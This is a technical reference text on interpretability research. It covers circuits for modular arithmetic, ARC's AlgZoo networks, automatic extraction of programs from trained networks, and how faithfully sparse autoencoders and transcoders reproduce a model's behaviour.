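The explanation holds for the networks that Nanda and colleagues studied, but other networks can learn the same task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which simple networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are possible answers. For 113 answers, that would be 56 frequencies instead of five. Changing the training settings also led to different circuits. The paper proposes that a more abstract algorithm unites these solutions. If that is right, researchers may agree on how networks add in general but still have to work out the details for each one.

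*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the explanation to other group operations, such as reshuffling a set of objects one way and then another. A network could store each reshuffling as a matrix (a grid of numbers) and multiply the matrices to find the combined effect. Rotations are a special case of this, so modular addition would be one example of a general method. However, as mentioned earlier, later teams twice found explanations of such networks incomplete.

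Networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime number also learn an algorithm that is easy to describe, although an earlier analysis made it look much less tidy than the one for addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) broke the weights down into frequencies suited to addition and reported that the networks used all of them about equally. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) uses the equivalent frequencies for multiplication and shows that only a few of them matter.

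The network turns multiplication into addition, much as people once did with tables of logarithms. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For instance, 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵, because 81 and 243 leave remainders of 4 and 5 when divided by 7. To multiply 4 by 5, one can add the exponents to get 3⁹. The powers repeat every six steps, so 3⁹ is the same as 3³, which is 6, the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. A network that looks impossible to read may therefore use a simple algorithm that nobody has thought to look for.

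### AlgZoo

The networks in AlgZoo have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks on lists of numbers. ARC argues that researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding very complex models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. If people are ever to understand a language model with billions of parameters completely, they should first find it easy to understand a network with a few hundred.

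ARC also sets an unusually strict standard for explanation. For ARC, explaining a network means estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. ARC calls this a mechanistic estimate. Someone who knows only that a network chooses among ten options could estimate its accuracy at 10%, but that would be a very poor explanation.

One way to test a mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy is to compare it with random sampling. The accuracy of a small network is easy to measure by running it on random inputs. If the network is right 95% of the time, 10,000 inputs typically give a figure within about 0.2 percentage points of its true accuracy. A good mechanistic estimate should come at least as close with the same amount of computation.

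The stricter test, called surprise accounting, adds up the coincidences that an explanation relies on. A fact with a one-in-two chance of being true counts as one bit of surprise, and a match to one part in 2,048 counts as 11 bits. Training selects one set of weights from a huge number of possibilities, and this selection can also be measured in bits. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total surprise is no greater than the amount of selection. Otherwise, the explanation depends on coincidences that training does not account for.

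ARC spent most of its effort on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update their neurons after each. The smallest handles lists of two numbers and has two neurons and 10 parameters.

ARC's handmade version, which is always right, shows how such a network can work. If the numbers are *x* and then *y*, its two neurons end up holding *y* − *x* and *x* − *y*, with negative values replaced by 0. For the list 3, 5, they hold 2 and 0. The final weights give the first position a score of 2 and the second a score of −2, so the network picks the 3.

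The trained version does almost the same thing, but in some cases it multiplies the two numbers by slightly different amounts before comparing them. The multipliers differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network makes mistakes only when the numbers are very close. On a graph with one number on each axis, the mistakes lie in two thin wedges beside the diagonal. The test numbers come from a normal distribution, which makes every direction from the origin equally likely, so the error rate equals the fraction of a full circle that the wedges cover. That fraction is 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Getting an equally accurate estimate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

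ARC counts about 40 bits of surprise in this explanation. Checking the signs and rough sizes of the weights accounts for 14 bits, and comparing multipliers in the other cases accounts for 4. The two near-matches account for the remaining 22. ARC thinks training plausibly did about 40 bits of selection, so it counts the network as fully understood.

This method works case by case, and the number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the list. ARC had to use approximate symmetries to keep the work manageable for lists of three numbers, and checking every case was no longer practical for lists of ten.

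| Numbers in the list | Neurons | Parameters | Accuracy of trained network | Accuracy of handmade network | ARC's view of its understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | Almost 100% | 100% | Full |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less full |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% | Incomplete |

### What remains unexplained in the 432-parameter network

ARC did find understandable parts in the largest of these three networks. One neuron approximately tracks the maximum of all the numbers before the latest, and a second records how much the latest number raises that maximum. Three others compare the latest number with a maximum, which for two of them excludes one particular earlier number.

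Such maxima are useful for the task. In the list 4, 9, 6, leaving out the 4 or the 6 gives a maximum of 9, but leaving out the 9 gives 6. This shows that 9 is the largest number and 6 the second-largest. ARC extended the idea by building a network by hand that leaves out each of the ten positions in turn. It is more accurate than the trained network, but it needs 22 neurons instead of 16.

ARC's explanation of the trained network covers only five of its 16 neurons, and most of the other 11 have many more connections. The descriptions of those five are approximate, and ARC has not calculated how the errors add up. ARC cannot use the descriptions to work out why the network is right 95.3% of the time.

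Readers made further progress after ARC posted the challenge online. One found that four neurons closely follow a simple formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that the network works differently depending on which of the two largest numbers comes first. When this reader set all the other numbers to zero, accuracy rose to 100%, which suggests that the smaller numbers cause the mistakes.

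The second reader then wrote out which neurons are active at each step after a large number arrives. The later steps could then be combined into one linear calculation for each pair of positions. This account is much fuller than ARC's own, but it still began with patterns the reader had observed by running the network. A mechanistic estimate would have to derive those patterns from the weights and then calculate how often they lead to the right answer. ARC has said that matching random sampling on most of its larger networks would be a major research breakthrough.

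### Why size is a poor guide to difficulty

The modular-addition network has more than 500 times as many parameters as the 432-parameter AlgZoo network that ARC could not fully explain, but it was easier to describe because its parameters are highly repetitive. Hundreds of its neurons work with the same five frequencies, and removing everything else improves the result. The curve circuit is repetitive too, because it contains rotated copies of the same parts. But in the AlgZoo network, switching off almost any neuron greatly reduces accuracy, so researchers can't ignore the ones they find confusing.

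Part of the difference also comes from what the researchers were trying to show. Nanda and colleagues asked whether the network would still work after they replaced its parts with a formula. ARC wants to know whether an explanation can predict how well the original works. ARC's handmade network for ten numbers does the task better than the original, so it might look like a success by a standard closer to Nanda and colleagues'. But it doesn't explain the 4.7% of lists that the original gets wrong, and someone worried about a model's rare failures would need that explanation.

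Handmade versions can also make researchers' understanding look better than it is. In all three cases, people knew the right answer and could fill gaps in their understanding of the network with their own solution. The design of ARC's 22-neuron network, for example, came as much from knowing how to find a second-largest number as from the five neurons that inspired it. Nobody has a solution of their own for most of what a language model does.

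## Can a program be extracted from a trained network automatically?

Automatic methods can extract short, working programs from small networks that do one simple task, such as adding binary numbers or copying a list. Nobody has extracted a program from a whole language model, and the researchers with the most successful method doubt that a short one exists.

Automatic extraction is attractive because it could work for tasks that people don't know how to program. The handmade circuits described above relied partly on researchers already knowing the right answer.

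### Learn, extract and verify

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that people should use neural networks to discover algorithms but not to run them. Their plan has four steps:

1. Train a network on a task.
2. Use AI to extract the algorithm that the network has learned and write it as ordinary code.
3. Prove that the code meets a formal specification, which people control.
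4. Run the code instead of the network, on hardware that refuses any program without a valid proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro want a network for the first step because training can improve it gradually. A small change in a weight makes a small change in the error, which indicates how to adjust the weight. A search through all possible Python programs has no such guidance. This advantage disappears once training is over. They write, "The black box helps for learning, not for execution," and expect no loss of performance from replacing the network with code.

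A proof can be very hard to find but is easy to check. One checker for mathematical proofs is only 300 lines of Python. People could therefore rely on a proof without trusting the AI that found it. AI systems have become much better at finding proofs since 2023, so this part of the plan now looks more realistic.

The other parts are more doubtful. Networks are good at discovering algorithms because they can improve gradually, but that doesn't mean their discoveries will fit into a program that people or theorem provers can handle. Someone also has to write the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with easy cases, such as a guarantee that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They leave requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" for later.

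A language model could also write the code itself, without anyone examining its weights. But Tegmark and Omohundro suspect that only an AI with at least human-level general intelligence could turn everything it knows into code, and by the time such an AI exists, it may be too late to make AI safe.

### MIPS

Tegmark and others tried the plan on a small scale. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, present MIPS (Mechanistic-Interpretability-based Program Synthesis), which trains a recurrent network on a task and turns it into Python. After each item in a list, the network updates its hidden state, the set of numbers it carries forward, and uses that state to produce an output. MIPS has four stages:

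1. Train the simplest network that works. MIPS tries larger and larger networks until one gets every test answer right, then searches back for the smallest that does.
2. Simplify its weights. Many different sets of weights compute the same function, so MIPS converts the network to a tidier set and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. For a network that adds up the last five numbers, this replaced a program full of constants such as 198 and 483 with one that simply stores the five numbers and adds them.
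3. Convert the network to a finite-state machine, which has a limited number of states and a table giving the next state for each input. The hidden state could in principle take any value, but in practice its values often form tight clusters. MIPS labels each cluster with bits or whole numbers. If the values are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so MIPS can relabel them as 1, 2, 4 and 5.
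4. Find the simplest Boolean or whole-number formulas that reproduce the table, and put them into a Python loop.

For binary addition, 10,000 recorded hidden states formed just four clusters. Four states are equivalent to two bits, which turned out to be the current digit of the answer and the carry. Rewritten with clearer names, the main part of the extracted program looks like this:

```
for x, y in zip(first, second):
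    digit = x ^ y ^ carry
    carry = (x + y + carry) > 1
    answer.append(digit)
```

Here `x` and `y` are the next digits of the two numbers, and `carry` starts at 0. The symbol `^` gives 1 if an odd number of the values are 1. To add 3 and 1, the program reads their binary digits from right to left, as 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0. The first pair gives the digit 0 and a carry of 1. The second pair plus the carry also gives 0 and a carry of 1. The third pair plus the carry gives 1 and no new carry. The answer from left to right is 100, which is 4 in binary.

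Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a language for proving that programs are correct, to show that this program correctly adds any binary numbers, including ones outside the test set. They had to do some of this by hand. This work completes the whole plan for one task, but any programmer could have specified and solved that task without a network.

MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks in its benchmark. GPT-4 Turbo, given example inputs and outputs and three attempts at each task, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The comparison dates from January 2024, and language models have become much better at programming since then, so it doesn't show how MIPS would do against a recent model.

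The benchmark included only tasks on which a network had reached 100% accuracy, but MIPS failed to extract a correct program from almost half of these networks. It also failed on some tasks very similar to those it solved. For example, it extracted a program for addition in base 2 but not in base 3, and for addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4.

Michaud and colleagues give two main reasons for the failures. In some networks, noise put a few wrong numbers in the table, so no simple formula fitted it. Others stored information as continuous quantities, so they had no small set of states to find.

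### A transformer designed for extraction

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the approach to transformers and to continuous quantities, using a specially designed network called the Discrete Transformer. Like the networks of Friedman and colleagues described earlier, it keeps its variables separate and gradually settles on one option for each choice during training. Each variable is a single number. Attention heads can only copy a number from one position to another, and small MLPs do arithmetic on two numbers at a time.

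These restrictions make extraction much easier. For each head, the method tests whether it always looks back a fixed distance or picks the largest or smallest recent value. For each MLP, it searches for a formula that fits the inputs and outputs. One task was to output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits was 1. The raw program contained coefficients such as 3.57 and −0.41, but it simplified to *x* + *y* − 2*xy*, which gives the correct output for every pair of bits.

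On 24 tasks with whole-number answers, the extracted programs were perfect on 20, compared with 21 for MIPS. The method also produced accurate programs for five tasks with continuous quantities, such as calculating a moving average, which MIPS cannot handle. Zhang and colleagues had left out tasks whose rules their formula search could not express.

They could also change which program the network learned. It normally used an MLP to calculate the larger of two numbers, but when they removed the MLPs, it learned to pick out the larger number with an attention head. An extracted program may therefore be only one of several that fit the data equally well. Zhang and colleagues say their design gives up some expressive power for readability. Tasks that combine information from many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer.

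### Training a network to read weights

Another approach is to train one network to translate another's weights into code. Training requires many networks, each paired with the program it implements. Tracr, the compiler described earlier, can supply these pairs. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated random RASP programs, compiled them into transformer weights and trained a decoder to recover the programs.

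The decoder reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly. It produced a functionally equivalent program, one that gives the same outputs, for 73% of them. This figure counts whole programs, not the weights or lines recovered. Two equivalent programs can differ harmlessly, for example by doing two independent steps in the opposite order.

This success may not carry over to ordinary trained networks, whose weights are much less tidy than compiled ones. The decoder was also about a thousand times the size of the networks it could decode. A similar decoder for language models would need examples of language models paired with their programs, and Lindner and colleagues expect that nobody will ever compile a full language model with Tracr.

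### Rewriting an ordinary transformer as a program

Huang and colleagues don't need paired examples, and they work with ordinary transformers trained by standard methods. They first rewrite the whole network as a program, which is often far too long to read, and then shorten it. Their language, D-RASP, is a version of RASP in which attention works as it does in a real transformer.

The rewrite relies on the residual stream being a sum. It starts as a vector for the token plus a vector for its position. When an attention head compares two positions, the comparison therefore splits into four parts: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each part becomes a line of the program, as does each piece of information the head can move and each contribution to the final scores.

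A transformer with one layer and one head becomes a program of 13 lines. Each layer can use the outputs of all earlier layers, so the number of possible paths grows exponentially with depth. The lines are easier to read than the original weights because most variables have one entry per token in the vocabulary or one per position. For example, a matrix might show how strongly one token attends to another.

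Layer normalisation divides the stream by an amount that depends on the input. The program gives exactly the same outputs as the network if and only if dividing by a fixed amount instead would not change the network's behaviour. In practice, Huang and colleagues accept networks that approximately meet this condition.

They then shorten the program in three ways:

- They train a gate for each connection. Closing a gate replaces the information that passes through it with a constant. The training penalises both the number of open gates and any change in the network's predictions, measured by KL divergence. To avoid writing out millions of lines, they first remove large groups of connections and then look at the remaining ones in more detail.
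- They try to split each MLP into separate functions of one variable, and to replace these with standard operations from a library. One such operation keeps only the largest entry of a vector.
- They try to replace the matrices with standard ones, such as "attend to the position just before this one". If no standard matrix works, they look for a simpler matrix with mostly zeros and whole numbers.

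A program counts as a success if it matches the network on at least 90% of test inputs. To match on an input, it has to make the same prediction as the network at every position where the network was trained to give an answer. Successful programs matched the network on 95% of inputs on average.

The reduction in length can be very large. Huang and colleagues trained two networks to find the most frequent character in a string. The single-layer network became a program of 56 lines, and the four-layer network became one of 16,201,616 lines. Both shrank to equivalent three-line programs, which average the tokens to find each one's frequency and choose the most frequent.

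### A program for copying a list

One network learned to copy a list in which no item appears twice. In slightly simplified form, this is the program that the method extracted:

```
s1 = select(k=pos, q=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(k=a1, q=token, op=(k==q))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
logits = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits + bias)
```

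As in the attention heads described earlier, `q` is the query at the current position and `k` is the key at the position being compared with it. Suppose the list is 7, 3, 9, with a start marker before it and a separator after it, and the network has already copied the 7 and the 3.

| Position | Token | Previous token (`a1`) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | none |
| 1 | 7 | start |
| 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 |
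| 4 | separator | 9 |
| 5 | 7 | separator |
| 6 | 3 | 7 |

The first two lines of the program record the previous token at every position, as shown in the last column. The next two lines take the current token, which is 3 at position 6, and look for a position whose previous token was 3. Position 3 matches, so the program retrieves the token there, which is 9. The fifth line gives 9 a high score, and the last line turns the scores into probabilities.

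Special rules handle the two ends of the list. At the separator, the program retrieves the first item. After the last item there is nothing left to copy, so a constant bias makes the program output the end marker.

This is the induction circuit from the start of this reference, but here an automatic method found it and wrote it as a program. The program also shows why the items must all be different. If 3 appeared twice in the list, followed once by 9 and once by 5, two positions would match and the program would not determine which token to copy.

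Most extracted programs are less tidy. Standard library operations replaced only 34% of the attention comparisons, 30% of the steps that produce output scores and 19% of the MLP functions. People have to interpret the rest by looking at the matrices or sample inputs and outputs. In the sorting program, for example, a matrix shows that each number attends most to the next larger ones, and an MLP then picks the strongest candidate. Researchers can see how the program works, but it isn't yet ordinary code that a programmer could check line by line.

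### The link with longer inputs

Huang and colleagues wanted to test the idea, from earlier theoretical work, that if a short RASP program can solve a task, a transformer trained on short inputs should also succeed on longer ones (length generalisation). The transformer might do so because it has learned the short program. They trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150.

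For each task, the researchers took the network that performed best on longer inputs. Eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks had a network that generalised, and the method extracted a program for all eight. It failed on the other three, which were binary addition, copying a string with repeated symbols, and deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s.

The other tasks used formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, such as correctly nested brackets. The network had to predict which symbols could come next. Networks generalised on 14 of these 17 languages, and extraction succeeded on nine of those 14. It failed on the three languages where the network did not generalise.

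The link is looser when several networks learn the same task. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, changing only the random starting point:

| Task | Networks that generalised | Networks that yielded a program |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 10 | 10 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 |
| Copying, no repeated items | 7 | 7 |
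| Copying backwards, no repeated items | 8 | 9 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit in three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 |

So extraction fails on some networks that generalise and succeeds on a few that don't. When it succeeded, different networks often gave similar programs. All ten networks trained on the most-frequent-character task gave the same program, even though pruning had left seven different circuits among them.

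### What a failed extraction means

Huang and colleagues don't claim that their method works on every network. They argue that when it fails on a network that can't handle longer inputs, the network probably uses a tangle of rules of thumb and contains no short program to find, so the failure reveals something about the network rather than a fault in the method.

Six of the networks were almost perfect on short inputs but did badly on long ones. The method might have failed on these only because it had to imitate their erratic behaviour on long inputs, so the researchers tried requiring a match on short inputs alone. Extraction then succeeded for three of the six. These three had simple programs for the range they had mastered, although the programs could not explain the mistakes on longer inputs. For the other three, the match stayed close to zero once layer normalisation rescaled by fixed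 amounts. Their mechanisms may be complicated even on inputs they handle well, or they might be simple in a way that depends on normal rescaling.

The five formal languages on which networks generalised but extraction failed are harder to reconcile with the argument. All five networks were 100% accurate on the longest inputs. One of them recognised brackets nested up to three deep, yet the method succeeded for depths of two, four and 12. Huang and colleagues accept that the method can miss a short program if layer normalisation is essential, as it was in all five cases. They call such misses uncommon, but five out of 14 is a substantial share.

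Some evidence supports their view even here. When they allowed normal rescaling and pruned again, most of the networks that had failed still needed a large share of their connections. Theory also predicts that no program for one of the five languages can exist in a closely related version of RASP.

A better test would use networks known to contain a short program in an untidy form. Researchers could compile a program with Tracr, compress or retrain the network while checking that the mechanism survives, and then try to extract the program again. If that failed, the method would be at fault. They could also extend the method to handle normal rescaling and see whether the five languages then yield programs. Without tests like these, researchers could easily mistake a failed extraction for proof that the network contains no short program.

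### Prospects for language models

Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model reduces to a simple RASP program. Each of their small networks learned one task with exact rules, whereas a language model learns from very varied text, and any program equivalent to it would have to include a great deal of grammar and factual knowledge. They think a language model might still contain short programs for particular tasks. For example, researchers have found induction circuits in real language models, which do the same job as the copying program above.

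Their method would also need changes before anyone could use it to look for such programs in current models. It works on GPT-2-style transformers, which give each position its own vector, and most recent models represent positions differently.

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, tried a less ambitious approach on real language models. They gave another language model examples of each head's attention patterns and asked it to write a Python program that predicts those patterns from the text. They then replaced the heads' attention patterns with the programs' predictions, starting with the heads whose programs matched best. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy loss) by as little as 16%, which is an increase of about 0.15 in the loss. They tested this on simple children's stories from the same collection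 they had used to write the programs.

Much of this success came from heads that do little. Many heads attend mainly to the first token, a pattern that is easy to program. In TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), replacing up to about a quarter of the heads with programs worked no better than switching those heads off. The programs did work better than switching heads off in GPT-2 and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

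Even a perfect match would leave most of the model unexplained. The programs predict where a head attends, but the original weights still determine what information it moves, and the MLP layers are unchanged. The programs also work directly from the text, sometimes with standard software for analysing grammar, while the real heads use the output of earlier layers. A program may therefore predict where a head attends without showing how the network computes it. For almost every head in GPT-2 and TinyLlama, the best match was a program that the language model had written for a different head.

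## How much of a language model survives when its layers are replaced by sparse features?

On varied text, sparse features preserve only part of a language model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP layer of an 18-layer language model, and the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of a set of moderately difficult prompts. Some other replacements score much higher, but on easier tests or with less of the network replaced.

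Researchers replace a layer with a trained substitute built from thousands or millions of features. This approach doesn't require the network to contain a short program, so they can apply it to a whole language model, which nobody has managed with program extraction.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder works on the activations at one place in a network, such as the residual stream after a particular layer. It turns this vector, *x*, into a longer list of feature values, *f*, most of which are zero, and then tries to reconstruct *x* from the list:

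*f* = σ(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *c*

Each row of the encoder matrix *E* determines what one feature responds to. Each column of the decoder matrix *D* is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction. The vectors *b* and *c* are constants, and σ sets negative or small values to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between *x* and *x̂* while keeping the number of active features low.

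Suppose *x* has two entries and the autoencoder has three features, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can reconstruct the activation (3, 4) exactly by giving the third feature a value of 5. For the activation (3.5, 4), the closest reconstruction with the third feature alone is (3.18, 4.24). Giving the third feature a value of 5 and the first a value of 0.5 removes the error, but uses two features instead of one. Real autoencoders have the same trade-off between accuracy and sparsity.

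Researchers have several ways to keep most features at zero. Early sparse autoencoders penalised large feature values, which also made the nonzero values too small. TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of the largest values. JumpReLU autoencoders set a feature to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned in training.

The number of features in an autoencoder doesn't measure how many concepts the model has, because many features can go unused. Shi and colleagues report that up to 90% of the features in very large autoencoders can stay inactive on every input. Gao and colleagues changed the training and cut the inactive share to 7% in their 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4. An autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet used roughly 12 million of its 34 million features.

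To measure a sparse autoencoder's fidelity, researchers replace the activations *x* at one point in the network with the autoencoder's reconstruction *x̂*, then run the remaining layers. All the layers before and after that point still do their original computation, so even a perfect autoencoder would only describe the information at that point, without explaining how any layer produced it.

### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

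A transcoder replaces a computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored the method in *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024). The equations look almost the same:

*f* = σ(*Ex* + *b*)

*ŷ* = *Df* + *c*

Here *x* is the input to an MLP layer, and training brings *ŷ* close to the layer's output, *y*, so the transcoder can replace the layer. Researchers can also calculate the direct connection between two features from what one writes and what the other reads, which is much harder when an ordinary MLP layer lies between them. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders for models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

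With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same concept often appears again and again as a new feature. A cross-layer transcoder lets one feature write to several layers instead. Each layer *n* still has its own encoder, which produces the features *f*ₙ from that layer's input, but the output combines features from that layer and all earlier ones:

*ŷ*ₙ = *D*₁→ₙ *f*₁ + *D*₂→ₙ *f*₂ + … + *D*ₙ→ₙ *f*ₙ + *c*ₙ

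The matrix *D*₁→ₙ converts features from layer 1 into their contribution to layer *n*. These decoder matrices make cross-layer transcoders very large. A 16-layer model needs 16 decoders if each layer has its own transcoder, but 136 if features can also write to every later layer. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder with 65,536 features per layer for Llama-3.2-1B, a 16-layer model with about 1 billion parameters. With 136 decoders, the transcoder would have about 20 billion weights. Training took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs.

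### Running a model on its features

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder to build what could be called their full replacement model. It processes a prompt in this way:

1. The original attention heads move information between positions and add it to the residual stream.
2. The transcoder's encoder for the current layer reads the stream and determines which features are active.
3. The decoders add up what these features and those from earlier layers contribute to the current layer. This sum enters the stream in place of the MLP layer's output.
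4. The next layer's attention heads read the altered stream, and the process repeats. After the last layer, the original output step produces the token probabilities.

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active for each token. Its reconstruction error was about 11.5%, on a scale adjusted for the size of the MLP outputs. This replacement agreed with the original model on about half of the prompts. Smaller cross-layer transcoders agreed less often, and so did separate transcoders with the same total number of features.

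Ameisen and colleagues used 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a more capable model. The error was 21.7%, almost twice as high, even though an average of 235 features were active. The agreement figure of one half therefore shouldn't be used as an estimate for Haiku.

### Why an exact match can be misleading

Ameisen and colleagues mostly studied a different version, the local replacement model, which they build for one prompt at a time:

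1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the factors that layer normalisation divides by, and the output of each MLP layer.
2. They run the transcoder on the recorded activations and subtract its output from each MLP layer's output. The difference is the error term for that layer and position.
3. They build a copy that uses the recorded attention patterns and normalisation factors. In place of each MLP layer, it adds the transcoder's output and the error term.

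The copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Because the attention patterns and normalisation factors are fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. Researchers can draw these contributions as a graph. For example, when the 18-layer model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG", the graph showed features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activating features for their first letters, which raised the probability of "DAG".

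However, the exact match is no evidence that the transcoder is accurate. If an MLP layer outputs 5 and the transcoder outputs 4, the error term is 1. A useless transcoder that always output 0 would have an error term of 5, and the output and error term would still add up to 5.

The local version also can't replace the original model, because each new prompt needs new attention patterns and error terms, which researchers get by running the original on that prompt. That run already produces the original's answer. The local version is a tool for analysing the original, and only the full replacement model is a candidate for a partly rebuilt system.

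A better measure of a local replacement model is the replacement score, the share of the influence on the output that researchers can trace back through features to the prompt's tokens rather than to error terms. In one example, the score was 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for separate transcoders. Draye and colleagues report about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Like the graphs, the score takes the attention patterns as given.

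Error terms also matter in image generators. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) built local replacement models for FLUX.1 schnell, which turns random noise into a picture in four steps. When they traced features in the part of the network that processes the image, the earlier features in their simplified graphs accounted for 46% of the input and error terms for 30%.

Such an incomplete account can still help people change the original model. FLUX tends to draw objects in their usual colours, so a request for a white stop sign often produces a red one. Across eight prompts with unusual colours, the model used the requested colour 36% of the time. Suppressing a feature for red areas raised this to 56%. When Mazur and colleagues also suppressed three features that the graph linked to it, the figure rose to 82%, but the object became unrecognisable in 14% of the images. A simpler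 method, which chose features that tend to be active together with the red feature, reached 77% but made the object unrecognisable in 22% of the images, so the main advantage of using the graph was that it damaged fewer images.

### Measured fidelity

Mazur and colleagues also tested FLUX without error terms. They replaced 32 MLPs at once, two in each of the first 16 blocks, and left the MLPs in the other 41 blocks unchanged. Across 512 prompts, the final internal versions of the images, before conversion into pixels, had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with those from the original model. The pictures kept their overall composition and style, but textures, small objects and sharp edges changed.

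*Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* reports that a replacement for ESM2, a model trained on protein sequences, kept 82–89% of the original's performance. The table lists these results alongside those for language models.

| Model | What researchers replaced | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Gao and colleagues) | Activations at one layer | Loss on text, converted to pretraining compute recovered | 10% |
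| 18-layer language model (Ameisen and colleagues) | All MLP layers | Same top token, on prompts the original got right with less than 80% confidence | About 50% |
| Qwen-3, 0.6 and 14 billion parameters (*What Happens Inside Agent Memory*) | All MLP layers | Same top token, on prompts about managing memories | 98.7% |
| Qwen-3, 4 and 8 billion parameters (*What Happens Inside Agent Memory*) | All MLP layers | Same top token, on prompts about managing memories | 97.3% |
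| ESM2 (*Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*) | Computation across layers | Share of original performance | 82–89% |
| FLUX.1 schnell (Mazur and colleagues) | 32 MLPs, with others unchanged | Cosine similarity of final internal images | 0.78 |

These numbers can't be ranked from best to worst. The GPT-4 autoencoder's 10% looks worst partly because the share of pretraining compute recovered is a strict measure. The autoencoder also replaced activations at only one layer, which should do less damage than replacing every MLP layer. A cosine similarity between images can't be converted into a measure based on tokens.

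The Qwen-3 results come from an unusually narrow test. The prompts belong to a system that stores facts about a user between conversations. In one type, the model has to compare a new fact with a stored one, and the prompt ends where the model must write "ADD", "UPDATE", "DELETE" or "NONE". Two models can agree on one of four words much more easily than on the next word of an essay. Each model received 50 prompts for each of three tasks, so 98.7% means 148 matches out of 150, and 97.3% means 146.

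*What Happens Inside Agent Memory* doesn't say whether this test left out the error terms. It seems to have done so, because with them the match should have been exact apart from rounding. There is some reason for caution about such high scores, though, because Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied the same public collection's transcoder for the 4-billion-parameter model and described it as weak.

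Small differences between models can also affect how accurately transcoders reconstruct their activations. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) tested two versions of CLIP, a model that processes images in patches. The reconstructions were more accurate for the version with smaller patches. The paper suggests that each small patch contains less information, so its activations are simpler to approximate.

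None of the language-model tests in the table involved generating a long answer. If a replacement chose a different token from the original 1.3% of the time, independently at each step, it would have only about an even chance of reproducing a 50-token answer exactly. Some differences would be harmless changes in wording, but others could alter the rest of the answer. A fair comparison would run several replacements of the same model on the same varied text, without error terms, and report both the loss and the agreement with the original model. None of the tests replaced the features with written descriptions, which would be harder still.

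### Where the detail is lost

A sparse list of features leaves out part of each activation. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that some of what is missing may be rare concepts that have no feature of their own. Adding features reduces the error but can also make the features harder to interpret. The researchers wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but each feature covered only some. Larger transcoders tended to have more specific features.

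A specific feature can also take over part of a general one's job. For example, a feature for American cities may not respond to New York and Los Angeles, which have features of their own. A training method called Matryoshka reduces this problem by requiring the first features in the list to reconstruct the activations well without the rest. Shi and colleagues report that in one test on first letters, it cut the measured rate of such gaps from 0.49 to 0.05, but the features explained two percentage points less of the variation in the activations.

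Squared error is also an imperfect guide to which details matter. It gives most weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot, even if later layers hardly use them. Shi and colleagues describe a sparse autoencoder that devoted 593 features to one such direction, although disrupting it barely changed the model's output. Another autoencoder, trained to preserve the output as well as later activations, devoted only two features to it. At the same sparsity, autoencoders trained this way increased the loss by less than 45% of the usual amount. But when researchers trained autoencoders only to preserve the output, they got different features each time, and the network reached its output by different routes.

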